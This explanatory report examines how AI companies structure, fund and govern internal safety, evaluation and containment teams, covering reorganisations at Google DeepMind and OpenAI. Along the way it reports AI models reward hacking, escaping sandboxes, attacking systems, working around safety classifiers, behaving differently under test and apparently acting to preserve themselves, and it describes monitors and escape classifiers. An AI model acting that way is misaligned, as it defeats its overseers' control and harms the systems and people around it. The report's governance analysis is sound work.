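# How AI companies organise, fund and govern their internal safety and containment research

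## What do internal AI safety and containment programmes do?

Companies that build the most capable AI models, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, employ staff to find out whether those models are dangerous, make them safer and keep them confined during tests. The models are large neural networks trained on text, images and code. Companies sell them as chatbots, programming tools and "agents", which carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Some safety staff do open-ended research that may take years, while others run tests that must be finished by a release date.

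### The kinds of work

Alignment research is work on making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend. Much of it concerns training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks in simulated settings called environments, and a grader rewards good results. If the grader has a flaw, training can reinforce cheating, known as reward hacking, instead of the skill the developers wanted. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an experiment in which the company, which makes the Claude models, deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments that were open to cheating. In simulated exercises, the model then broke out of its sandbox (an isolated computing environment) and attacked simulated company systems. Neither the same model before that training nor several public Claude models misbehaved to the same degree. Such work is mainly for the teams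 that prepare training runs, who need to know which environments to repair. In April 2026 Anthropic froze changes to its production environments for about a month, flagged more than a tenth of them, and reinstated those only after they were fixed.

Containment research develops ways to keep an AI system within the access and environment that its developers have given it, including during tests. It produces sandboxes, network rules and monitors for evaluators, training teams and any employee who runs agents on company machines. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models under test had reached real computer systems. The company then built a classifier, an automatic filter that detects attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

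A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could cause or enable severe harm, for example through cyberattacks or biological weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports several such tests. Specialists developed catastrophic scenarios with the model and scored its help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and simple web searches) to 4 (insights that few experts could supply). The biologists' median score was 2. Two chemists rated the model on a par with a knowledgeable expert and a third gave it 0, which shows how much the result depends on the rater. On two long automated virology tasks the model scored 0.81 and 0.87, and Anthropic counts any score above 0.80 as notable. Anthropic concluded that it should treat the model as able to help people with basic technical training make known weapons, but not as a substitute for the rare specialists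 who could develop new ones. Managers use such conclusions to decide what precautions a model needs and whether to release it.

Product safeguards limit what customers can do with a finished model. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Fable is on general sale with classifiers that block high-risk requests in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos is offered to vetted users with some of these classifiers relaxed. Product teams have to deal with the consequences, including harmless requests blocked by cautious classifiers.

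Security staff protect model weights and the company's systems from theft and intrusion. In a security drive that began in April 2026, Anthropic redirected about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. It also reduced the number of accounts with standing access to weights or customer data, and set computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. Security and containment overlap here, because blocking outgoing traffic makes it harder for a thief to extract weights and for a model to reach the internet.

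Team names only loosely match these categories. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) mentions a Frontier Red Team, an Alignment Science team and a Safeguards team.

### One model from training to release

Suppose that a company is training a model called Heron. The model is invented, but its path follows published practice.

Before the run starts, alignment staff check Heron's training environments for flaws that reward cheating, and security staff decide who can access the weights. During the run, engineers save snapshots of the partly trained model for evaluators to test. The evaluators also get a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, because a model that refuses harmful requests may look less capable than it is. METR, an independent research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that they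 typically call for evaluations during training, before deployment and after it. Engineers may undo part of the run if they find signs of cheating, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it rolled back three days of training on its Mythos Preview model.

In some tests, Heron has to attack computer systems. For these, containment staff build a sandbox with no internet access, verify that it is sealed, and run a monitor that can halt the test. Anthropic now asks its outside testers to also have the model try to escape before the test, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox.

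Then the company's own engineers start to use Heron, perhaps to write the code that will train its successor. This is called internal deployment, which means that the company's own staff or systems use a model, often before its public release. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is its safety framework, a published policy that links levels of model capability or risk to required precautions and decisions. It describes the particular danger of internal deployment, which is that a model used heavily inside an AI company could have the opportunity to manipulate the training of later models or the evidence about their safety. So containment and security staff log and review Heron's actions. When Anthropic monitored Mythos 5.1 at this stage, it caught the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs.

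Heron might never be released publicly. In August 2026, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* described an internal model that appeared more powerful than Mythos and that Anthropic did not intend to release. A check done just before public release would never apply to such a model. California's law SB 53, however, requires large developers to share their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use with the state's Office of Emergency Services, as METR's *Frontier AI regulations* explains.

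If the company plans to sell Heron, evaluators test the final version, while safeguards staff choose its filters and try to break them. Someone in management then weighs the results and decides whether to release it. The company publishes a system card, a long document of test results. After release, safeguards staff watch for misuse and for "jailbreaks", prompts that get round the filters.

### Why companies do this work themselves

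Outsiders take part at several of these points, but Anthropic ran most of the evaluations of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in-house, partly because outsiders have limited access. Schuett (2022) noted in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* that external auditors may lack context, that companies may not want to share sensitive information with them, and that an audit usually covers a single moment.

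Companies also do safety work in-house because it requires expertise and access. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) rates checks on a model's own behaviour as costly, partly because they need scarce specialists and secure access to training systems. Speed is another reason, since a finding about a half-trained model is most useful while training is still under way. The paper cites an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days. It also finds that external checks largely don't cover the risks of using a model internally before release, so the company's own staff may be the only people looking for those risks at that stage.

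This creates a conflict of interest. The company that judges whether Heron is safe enough will also earn money from it, and it pays the people who do the judging. A finding that delays Heron reduces the company's revenue and, if rivals carry on, weakens its market position. This can matter even when everyone acts in good faith, if staff recheck only the unwelcome results. Anthropic reported that its human reviewers had sometimes dismissed automated warnings about training environments as false alarms, which left flawed environments in use for longer. The company gave no motive, and the dismissals could have been simple errors, but each one also let training continue.

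Anthropic argues in its framework that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It therefore does not commit to following its own industry-wide recommendations if other developers do not. The argument may well be right, but a company with a product to sell also has a commercial reason to accept it. Anthropic itself wrote that the best arrangement would probably have third parties decide which developers' safety arguments are adequate.

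### Four powers that organisation charts blur

How much the conflict matters depends on who holds the powers in this table. Organisation charts rarely show this, and a safety team can have any one of the powers without the others.

| Power | What its holder decides | What a safety team cannot do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the research agenda | Which questions the team studies | Pursue a worrying result that managers did not ask about |
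| Controlling budget and computing power | How many people and chips the team has | Run experiments on models of realistic size |
| Access to unreleased models | Who may test Heron, in which version, and who may read its logs | Find a problem before the model is in use |
| Release authority | Whether training, internal deployment or release goes ahead | Stop a model, whatever the tests found |

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code that companies can use to comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories promise that their management bodies will oversee the allocation of staff, money, information and computing power to the people responsible for risk. Computing power needs to be listed separately from money because a team that can pay salaries may still have to wait for chips while the company trains its next model.

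Access to safety information varies, and having it does not give reviewers authority over publication. Anthropic redacted passages from the public version of one risk report but made them available to its internal Stress-Testing Team and to technical employees more broadly. It had earlier asked its Alignment Stress-Testing Team and METR to review a 2025 report on the risk that its models might carry out sabotage. The people who wrote that report largely agreed with the reviews but did not endorse every concern. The decision to publish was theirs, and they did not wait for consensus.

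Release authority is the formal power to approve, delay or stop a model's training and internal deployment as well as its release. An executive who can block only the public launch cannot control a model that the company keeps for internal use.

An embedded safety team reports to the managers who build the models, while an independent safety team has a separate reporting line and budget. Either kind of team may or may not have access to the models or authority over their release. An embedded team might work on Heron every day but have nobody outside the project to appeal to, or its head might be able to veto a release. An independent team might report to the board and still wait weeks for a copy of the model.

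### The three lines model

Many industries already divide such duties using a standard scheme called the three lines model. It splits risk work among those who run an activity, those who oversee its risks, and internal auditors who check both. Schuett traced the model's first explicit mention to about 2003 and its popularity to the years after the 2007–2008 financial crisis. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% said their organisation followed it.

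The first line runs the activity and is responsible for its risks. In Heron's case, that is the research lead, who has to remove the environments that reward cheating. The second line supports, monitors and challenges the first. For example, a risk officer might ask whether the evaluators tested the helpful-only version, and reject a reassuring score if they did not. Under the EU code, the executive in charge of this oversight must not also be responsible for research or product development.

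Internal audit is the third line. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) defines it as a function that is independent of senior management and reports to the board on whether risk management works. An auditor at Heron's company might check that the biological-weapons filter runs on all the traffic it is meant to cover. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported a gap of this kind at Anthropic, whose filters did not run on its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access, and they generated about 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging, so the flagged exchanges never reached a reviewer. Finding the gap required checking where the filter was running, because testing the filter itself would not have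 exposed it.

Banks, which have used the three lines of defence model longest, have found its divisions much less clear in practice than on paper. A UK parliamentary commission concluded in 2013 that the system had promoted "a wholly misplaced sense of security", in a passage quoted in Rhizome's *Who's on first, what's on second, who's covering third?* The commission found that responsibilities were blurred and that risk and audit officers lacked the status to challenge front-line staff. Soin, Varoutsa and Taylor interviewed 19 people in financial services for *Blurred lines* and found that firms interpreted the model differently. Some banks have since placed risk controllers inside the first line or created intermediate lines, according to *The three lines of defence*, an article on the trade site Risk.net. FMSB's *Spotlight Review 3 Lines Model and Risk Register* (2023) lists disputed accountabilities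 and excessive duplication among the model's difficulties.

Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the model reduces risk. The model's failures in banking are some evidence against it, but poor implementation could also explain them.

AI safety teams are especially hard to assign to one line. Alignment staff who repair Heron's training are doing first-line work, and if they then judge whether Heron is aligned, they are overseeing their own work. Schuett observed that technical safety teams rarely consider themselves responsible for risk management, and advised against giving them second-line duties. But Schuett also reported that second-line staff in banking often lack the expertise to challenge the people they oversee. At an AI company, much of that expertise is in the safety teams.

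## Where do safety teams sit inside AI companies?

Anthropic, Google and Microsoft each spread their safety staff over several departments. Some work beside the engineers who train the models, and others report to policy, legal or compliance executives. In the best documented case, Google in 2026 moved about 90 people who study the dangers of its models out of Google DeepMind, its main AI laboratory, and into the department that handles lobbying and public policy.

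### The arrangements at each company

Companies rarely publish organisation charts, so outsiders have to use safety frameworks, job adverts and news reports, some more than a year old, to work out where safety teams sit.

At Anthropic, alignment researchers work close to model development. Jan Leike, who had just joined to lead an alignment team, reported to the chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, according to press reports from 2024. The Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous capabilities, was instead part of the policy division and had about 15 members, according to press reports from 2025. Anthropic therefore put this kind of testing under a policy executive before Google did.

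Microsoft has kept its central rule-making group, the Office of Responsible AI, in its legal and public-policy department. In a 2024 transparency report, Microsoft counted more than 400 people working on responsible AI across the whole company, over half of them full time. It also has an AI Red Team, which it set up in 2018 to find weaknesses in its own models and products by attacking them.

Meta and xAI have published less about their staff. Under Meta's February 2025 safety framework, a leadership team reviews each risk assessment, but the framework does not specify how many people carry out the assessments or whom they report to. xAI, which became part of SpaceX in February 2026, planned in its August 2025 framework to appoint "risk owners", employees responsible for particular dangers. They could be full-time safety specialists or engineers who take on the role alongside other work.

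Alibaba and DeepSeek were among 17 Chinese companies that signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024. The signatories promised to set up a safety team or a similar structure but did not specify its size or whom it would report to. DeepSeek later published safety tests of its R1 model, but test results alone cannot show whether a standing team did the testing or whether that team could have objected to the release.

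The table gives a year for any description that may be out of date. It leaves out OpenAI, which has merged or dissolved several of its safety teams.

| Company | Known teams or roles | Reporting line | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Alignment Science, Frontier Red Team, Safeguards, Stress-Testing | Alignment under the chief science officer (2024); red team under policy (2025) | Red team about 15 (2025); others unclear |
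| Google DeepMind | AGI Safety and Alignment; teams for model behaviour, privacy and security | DeepMind's head, who reports to Google's chief executive | Unclear |
| Google, outside DeepMind | AI responsibility; trust and safety | Global affairs | About 90 in AI responsibility |
| Microsoft | Office of Responsible AI; AI Red Team | Office under legal and policy (2024); red team unclear | Over 400 across the company (2024) |
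| Meta | Risk assessors; a leadership team that decides (2025) | Unclear | Unclear |
| xAI (SpaceX) | Risk owners (planned in 2025) | Unclear | Unclear |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek | A promised safety team or structure (2024) | Unclear | Unclear |

### Google's teams before the reorganisation

Google has moved its responsibility staff more than once. Its Responsible Innovation team dates from 2018, when employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract that used Google's algorithms to analyse drone footage. *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* (Dave, 2024) describes the team as a group of about 30 people who checked projects against the company's AI principles. They carried out more than 500 reviews in 2023 and sometimes blocked projects, including image generators and voice-synthesis algorithms that people could have used to make deepfakes.

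In 2022 Google placed this team in the compliance office of its global affairs division. The company wanted more centralised governance across its products, but some team members feared they would end up protecting Google more than its customers. In January 2024, after the team's founder left the post, Google moved about 90% of the team to trust and safety, then also part of global affairs, which fights abuse of Google's services.

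A few months later, other staff moved in the opposite direction. Google's *Building for our AI future* announced in April 2024 that the research division's Responsible AI teams would join DeepMind, "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". It is unclear how many members of those teams were among the 90 people who left DeepMind two years later.

DeepMind also has an AGI Safety and Alignment Team, which its members Shah and Farquhar (2026) describe in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* as the main group at the company working directly on technical approaches to existential risk from AI, meaning risks to humanity's survival. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across all kinds of tasks.) The team studies whether people can supervise a model by reading the reasoning it writes out, examines what happens inside models, and tests them for sabotage.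 It also has AI systems debate one another, in the hope that a weaker judge can then oversee a stronger model. A hiring post, *AGI Safety and Alignment Google DeepMind is hiring*, named four leaders, Anca Dragan, Rohin Shah, Allan Dafoe and Dave Orr, with DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg as executive sponsor. *Google Deepmind*, an entry in Shallow Review's community survey of the field, also lists groups for risk assessment, loss of control, and mitigations such as banning accounts and training models to refuse.

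Google's Frontier Safety Framework began largely as this team's work. By July 2026, Shah and Farquhar write, the work had spread to "a huge number of teams across Google". One risk assessment can therefore depend on several departments. For Gemini 3 Pro, the alignment team contributed tests of stealth and situational awareness, which is a model's knowledge of its own circumstances. Partner teams contributed research on manipulation and cyberattacks. Moving any of these teams changes who must cooperate to complete an assessment.

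### DeepMind's change of leadership

Google bought DeepMind, a London company, in 2014 and merged it with Google Brain, its own AI research group, in 2023. *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026) announced a new structure on 5 August 2026. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, became its chair. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over Gemini and frontier research, reporting to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) points out that Kavukcuoglu did not inherit the title of chief executive.

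Google had delayed its next flagship Gemini model by two months because the model still lagged behind rivals in areas such as coding, according to *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle* (Cai, 2026). Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, had told hundreds of DeepMind employees in April to move faster. Kavukcuoglu was already responsible for building Gemini into Google's products, and a company spokesperson told Reuters that he would now have the final say on DeepMind's major decisions.

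The executive responsible for delivering Gemini now also runs the laboratory that employs DeepMind's remaining safety researchers. A researcher who disagreed with the head of Gemini could previously have appealed to DeepMind's chief executive, but the next step up is now Pichai. The practical difference may be small. Five of Cai's sources said that Kavukcuoglu had been overseeing model development for more than a year, and two said that Hassabis had begun handing over management of Gemini soon after the project started in 2023.

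Three DeepMind engineers, speaking anonymously in Fortune's *How stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026), worried that the laboratory was losing some of its independence to the rest of the company. One called the change a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend". DeepMind's autonomy had been shrinking for years. Huxiu's *DeepMind伦理学家Iason Gabriel* (2026) gives an earlier example: the terms of Google's 2014 purchase of DeepMind ruled out military use, but Google has since agreed to let the US military use its AI for any lawful government purpose.

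At a staff meeting on 6 August, Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu said that day-to-day work would stay the same and that several "nontechnical" teams would move from DeepMind into Google's corporate structure. Cai's report does not name those teams.

### The responsibility team moves to global affairs

Later that month Erin Woo of the Wall Street Journal reported, from an internal email, that Google was transferring DeepMind's AI responsibility unit to global affairs. The fullest open account of the Journal's story, Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026), puts the unit at roughly 90 people. Its staff test whether Google's models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and study the psychological effects of chatbots on users. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) dates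 the transfer to early September. If this was one of the "nontechnical" teams, the label fits poorly, since testing models for weapons risks requires scientists and access to the models.

Google's stated reason was that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would help them shape safety across its models and products. This makes some sense, because a tester who finds that a model reveals too much about a pathogen should be talking to an investigator who sees users asking for that information. If trust and safety still belongs to global affairs, as it did in 2024, the people who test Gemini for dangerous knowledge now share a department with those who handle abuse of Google's services.

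Staff objected to their managers that they expected to lose independence and see less of what the Gemini teams were building, according to Shopifreaks. DIGITIMES adds that employees feared this would make the team worse at spotting risks and cybersecurity threats in new models. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reports similar worries. Some members, who were among the people best placed to judge the new arrangement, tried to avoid it by asking to transfer to research groups that were staying in DeepMind. Managers turned them down, possibly because a testing programme cannot survive if its specialists leave one by one.

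The evidence about which teams stayed in DeepMind is weaker. An unsigned digest, Daily News' *Google Moves AI Responsibility Team Out of DeepMind, Raising Safety Independence Concerns*, lists safety teams for model behaviour, privacy and security as remaining. It does not name the AGI Safety and Alignment Team, but that team's work fits the description "model behaviour", so it very probably stayed. According to the same digest, the responsibility team keeps its access to DeepMind's computers. It could therefore still run large tests, but it would not learn through that access about things like a recent change to the training plan, which people hear about by working in the same group.

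The objection about independence seems odd at first, because the team no longer reports to the executive responsible for releasing Gemini. Oversight by a head of global affairs would also satisfy the European code's rule against combining risk oversight with research or product development.

Separating Gemini's testers from the engineers removes one source of pressure on them, but placing them in Google's global affairs department may have added another. The department argues Google's case to governments, including on how strictly to regulate AI. A test showing that Gemini could help someone build a weapon is awkward for the department because legislators who want tighter rules can use it. Members of the Responsible Innovation team feared the same conflict of interest in 2022.

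The size of that change depends on where the team reported before, which is unclear. DeepMind already grouped some safety work with policy. Stanford's speaker biography *Tom Lue* describes him as DeepMind's vice-president of Frontier AI Global Affairs, in charge of legal, public policy, and frontier safety and governance teams. If the responsibility team was in that group, it was already under a policy executive and mainly lost its place inside the laboratory.

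### What embedded teams gain and give up

The best argument for embedding safety teams is the work that an outside team could hardly have done. Shah and Farquhar's team helped add probes to Gemini's production safeguards. A probe is a small detector that reads a model's internal activity and flags signs of misuse. Adding one meant changing many parts of the software that runs Gemini. Outsiders could have invented the probe, but they would have needed Gemini's engineers to make those changes. The team also worked with Google's security staff to build monitors into the AI agents that Google uses internally.

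Access also improves the tests. Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested and behave differently, so the team builds "honeypots", opportunities for sabotage based on real deployment situations. A team without access to records of real use would have to invent its scenarios, which a model could more easily recognise as tests. Embedded researchers can also affect training. Huxiu reports that work by Iason Gabriel, a political philosopher at DeepMind, on why chatbots flatter their users has influenced how Google trains Gemini.

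The drawbacks of embedding a safety team are harder to observe, because their effects can look like a reasonable change of mind. Shah and Farquhar explain that their team used to avoid problems that were current priorities for Gemini, because those problems took a great deal of effort and seemed a poor guide to future risks. The team now works closely with Gemini staff to get its projects into production. It has good reasons, mainly that today's models are probably similar to the ones that will soon speed up AI research, so progress on them should carry over. It also says it picks projects whose results are likely to carry over. But a team under steady pressure to be useful to the product would have changed in the same way, and it is hard to tell from outside which explanation is right.

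Three of Cai's sources said staff under some of the leaders who left in August had been given unusual freedom to do research unrelated to training Gemini. Google did not immediately say what would happen to those staff or their projects.

Embedded safety teams can report unfavourable findings about their employer's models. Shah and Farquhar's group published a finding that Gemini sometimes behaved worse when it recognised a test, because it took the exercise as a trial of its strategic skill. This is limited evidence that such teams do more than flatter their employer, since outsiders cannot know how many findings were withheld, and most of the team's work on mitigations is unpublished. The team also investigated a model that seemed to be trying to preserve itself and concluded that ambiguous instructions explained the behaviour. That conclusion may well be correct, but it is also the one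 Google would have preferred, and it would carry more weight if somebody with no stake in Gemini had repeated the analysis.

### What independent teams gain and give up

A manager whose model is behind schedule has a reason to want a more reassuring interpretation of an alarming test result. If that manager also sets the tester's budget and promotion prospects, the tester has an incentive to provide one. A separate reporting line weakens that incentive. The record of Google's Responsible Innovation team suggests that a separate team can also stop projects, since it blocked image and voice products that other parts of Google had wanted to release.

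The record of Google's Responsible Innovation team also shows how such a team can lose importance without being abolished. Every project at Google had to go through a privacy review, but Dave found that most teams could choose whether to seek a review under the AI principles. The Responsible Innovation team reviewed the Bard chatbot and prompted a decision to limit its use of personal pronouns, so that users would be less likely to treat it as human. After the merger that created Google DeepMind, however, ethical review of the company's most advanced models, including Gemini, fell to DeepMind's own Responsibility and Safety Council.

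The team's weakness there came more from the review rules than from its position in the organisation. An independent team with a guaranteed right to test every major model, and a rule that nobody can skip the test, might have more influence than an embedded team that managers consult when they have time. Without those rights, independence mostly just separates the team from the people developing the models. Informal contact can make up for this for a while, but it fades as colleagues leave, and Google has recently lost several senior people from Gemini.

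A company can also combine the designs. Researchers who invent and install fixes stay with the engineers, while the people who judge whether a model is safe enough work elsewhere with the same access to models and logs. Google's 2026 arrangement looks a little like this, since the alignment researchers probably stayed and the weapons testers left. For this to work, the testers would need a written right to information as well as computers, and they would need to report to someone their findings wouldn't hurt, perhaps a board committee. Google has not promised either in its public statements about the move. Anthropic's Stress-Testing Team comes closer on access, since it saw the unredacted version of a risk report.

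### Evidence that would separate the designs

At Google, the weapons testers and the alignment team test the same models. In September 2026 the weapons testers changed departments and the alignment team probably did not, so comparing them could help show whether working inside the laboratory improves access. If it does, the weapons testers should now wait longer than before to receive a new model, while the alignment team's wait should stay about the same. The wait is the number of days between engineers saving a testable snapshot and each team starting work on it. It would also help to know whether the testers received the version without safeguards and how many of their requests for logs went unanswered. If none of this changed, formal access rights would seem to matter more than location.

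To judge a safety team's independence, an auditor could compare the team's first draft of a finding with the version that reached senior management, and note who asked for each change. Engineers and policy staff would probably soften different things. An engineer might dispute the method or ask for another run, while a lobbyist might object to a sentence that a legislator could quote. If re-tests follow alarming results much more often than reassuring ones of equal quality, managers are filtering the evidence, whichever department they belong to.

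The most informative cases are problems discovered after a release. For each one, an investigator should ask what the safety team knew beforehand. If the team never had the chance to look, it lacked access, which is the usual weakness of a separate team. If it reported the problem but nobody acted, it lacked influence, which can happen whether or not the team is separate. If it found the problem but kept quiet or softened its report, it lacked protection. A company would learn more from recording these cases over several years than from arguing about where the team belongs on the organisation chart.

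Even good records from Google would need careful interpretation. The company changed DeepMind's leadership, lost senior researchers and fell behind schedule in the same summer, and any of these could affect how quickly a team gets a model. Google also did not choose the transferred team at random. A company releases only a few major models a year, so one unusual launch could distort the result.

Google holds nearly all of this information. Outsiders can compare the reports Google publishes under its safety framework, such as the one for Gemini 3 Pro, and see whether the sections on weapons become less detailed or start to rely on older versions of a model. The public arguments about the move date from August 2026, before it took effect, so both the employees' warnings and Google's assurances were predictions.

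## Why are AI safety teams so often merged or dissolved?

Google moved its responsibility team to another department but kept it together. OpenAI has more often broken up its safety teams. It dissolved two in 2024 and another in early 2026. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that it had also dissolved a fourth, called Preparedness, but OpenAI says that team still exists. Several people who left blamed a rush to release products, while the company has cited integration and streamlining.

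### Four safety teams at OpenAI

| Team | Mandate | Leaders | Size | What happened | Where staff and duties went |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment (July 2023 to May 2024) | Find ways to control AI far more intelligent than people | Ilya Sutskever, Jan Leike | Unclear | OpenAI dissolved it when both leaders resigned | Other research teams |
| AGI Readiness (to October 2024) | Advise on whether OpenAI and the world were ready for AGI | Miles Brundage | Unclear | OpenAI dissolved it when Brundage left | Several teams, including Mission Alignment |
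| Mission Alignment (September 2024 to early 2026) | Promote and explain the company's mission | Joshua Achiam | Six or seven | OpenAI dissolved it and gave Achiam a new post | Other teams |
| Preparedness (from October 2023) | Assess catastrophic risks from models and design precautions | Aleksander Madry, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, Dylan Scandinaro | Unclear | Scandinaro stopped leading it in 2026; its survival is in dispute | Separate leads for each kind of risk |

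Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and Leike, its head of alignment, gave Superalignment four years to reach its goal. OpenAI promised the project 20% of the computing power the company already had (Fortune, 2024). In the team's best-known experiment, a small, old model supervised the training of a much stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising a superintelligence. The stronger model outperformed its supervisor, but usually did worse than if it had been trained on correct answers.

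OpenAI's Superalignment project lasted ten months. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in the same week of May 2024, and OpenAI said it would integrate the remaining staff more deeply into its research. John Schulman, a co-founder, took charge of alignment. Leike's disagreement with senior management had reached a "breaking point", according to Silicon UK's *Former OpenAI Executive Raises Safety Concerns*. In *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported his complaint that safety had come second to launching products.

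Others who left that year gave different reasons. Sutskever said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe AGI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance, had lost trust in the leadership's ability to handle AGI responsibly, according to *OpenAI 2024-2025* (2026), a history of the company. Schulman moved to Anthropic in August and wrote that a lack of support for alignment research was not the reason. Leike, his predecessor as head of alignment, had joined Anthropic a few months earlier after describing OpenAI's support for the work in nearly opposite terms.

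Silence from the others is hard to interpret because, until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign lifelong promises not to criticise it. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The company dropped the terms after journalists disclosed them. Fortune (2024) later reported Kokotajlo's estimate that nearly half of the staff working on AGI safety had left by August. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems".

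Brundage, who led OpenAI's AGI Readiness policy team, left in October 2024, saying that research outside the company would have more impact and that he wanted more freedom to publish. He also wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading lab was ready for AGI. OpenAI broke up the team, moving its economists under the chief economist and the rest of its staff to other teams. A policy researcher who had worked closely with Brundage left soon afterwards, citing his departure and the end of the team.

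OpenAI called its Mission Alignment team "a support function" that helped employees and the public understand the company's mission, Data Phoenix reported. The team's name has caused some confusion, and Gizmodo described it as the apparent successor to Superalignment. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that its seven employees moved to other teams. Achiam became "chief futurist", a post he left in July 2026. Ending the team probably stopped few or no experiments on models, and counting it alongside Superalignment exaggerates how much alignment research OpenAI broke up.

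Preparedness had a firmer basis because OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, calls for the kind of assessments the team was set up to make. That work has to continue as long as the framework does. The team had already survived two changes of leadership. OpenAI moved Madry to research on AI reasoning in July 2024, and Quiñonero Candela had stepped down by April 2025. A company spokesperson said then that Sandhini Agarwal, who led the internal group that advises on risk, was in effect running all the governance work. OpenAI did not recruit Scandinaro from Anthropic until February 2026.

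### The restructuring of July 2026

On 10 July 2026 Wired reported that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had told staff in a memo that safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese. She was already a vice-president of research and head of alignment, according to ThePrint's *OpenAI safety chief Johannes Heidecke to leave firm after reshuffle* (2026), and took the new post of VP of Research and Safety.

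Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, was leaving. He had joined the company in 2021 as a safety analyst and had held the post since 2024 (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). His responsibilities included model alignment, training rewards based on written rules, and tests for dangerous capabilities. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams, became interim head of safety systems under Glaese while OpenAI looked for a permanent replacement. Five weeks later, a company spokesperson called Jain "our head of safety", omitting "interim".

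In a public explanation, Chen referred to the continuing demands on safety. Linking safety more closely to research could help meet those demands, for the same reasons that favour embedded teams at Google. Glaese's background in alignment also makes her a more natural choice than an executive who had only run products.

The new structure also put one executive, Glaese, in charge of both advancing the models and judging their dangers. The European code requires those duties to be kept apart, so OpenAI would need somebody else in the oversight role to comply. Glaese may now have to choose between a research deadline and a safety team's request for more time. Two executives used to argue over such conflicts, but Glaese could now settle them before anybody else hears of them.

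Stan points out that this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had folded its safety organisation into a structure under a research lead. Agarwal left in July, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, left in August after less than a year, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). Axios also cited Wired's report that the teams responsible for aligning OpenAI's most powerful models were in the middle of a "messy reorganization".

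### Did OpenAI disband Preparedness?

The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The newspaper said senior staff in existing teams had taken over the team's areas of risk, including biology and cyberattacks. OpenAI had described the change as streamlining ahead of a stock listing, which could value it at $1 trillion according to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. The timing attracted attention because OpenAI had just disclosed that models under test had escaped and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

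OpenAI denied the report on 18 August. A spokesperson said the team still existed and had "strong research leaders" for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, all of whom reported to Jain. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) apologised for its earlier version of the story and said the only change to the team was Scandinaro's departure as head. Engadget cited only OpenAI's statement for this, so the correction adds little independent support to the denial. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when TNW added OpenAI's reply to *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).

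Both sides agree that different people lead the work on different risks, and that Scandinaro no longer runs Preparedness. He stayed at OpenAI to study what happens when AI systems improve themselves, and according to TNW nobody appears to have lost a job. The two sides disagree about whether the specialists still form one team, and whether they work inside other departments or in their own group under Jain.

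Both accounts could be close to the truth. If three leads report separately to Jain and nobody has replaced Scandinaro, an employee might reasonably say the team is gone, while a spokesperson could say it still exists because the same people work under the same executive. OpenAI could clear this up by saying whether Preparedness has a head, a budget and staff of its own. Its statement named Jain but none of the three leads.

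TNW argued in its original article that no single team now had the whole picture. OpenAI's reply partly answers that, since Jain could put the three assessments together, but Jain also has the rest of safety systems to run. Some dangers involve more than one specialist. An AI agent that hacks its way out of a test is a problem for the cyber lead, but it also raises questions about containment and about what the model was trying to do, so two leads could each assume the other was dealing with it. The head of Preparedness was responsible for noticing such gaps, although OpenAI had no permanent one for much of 2025.

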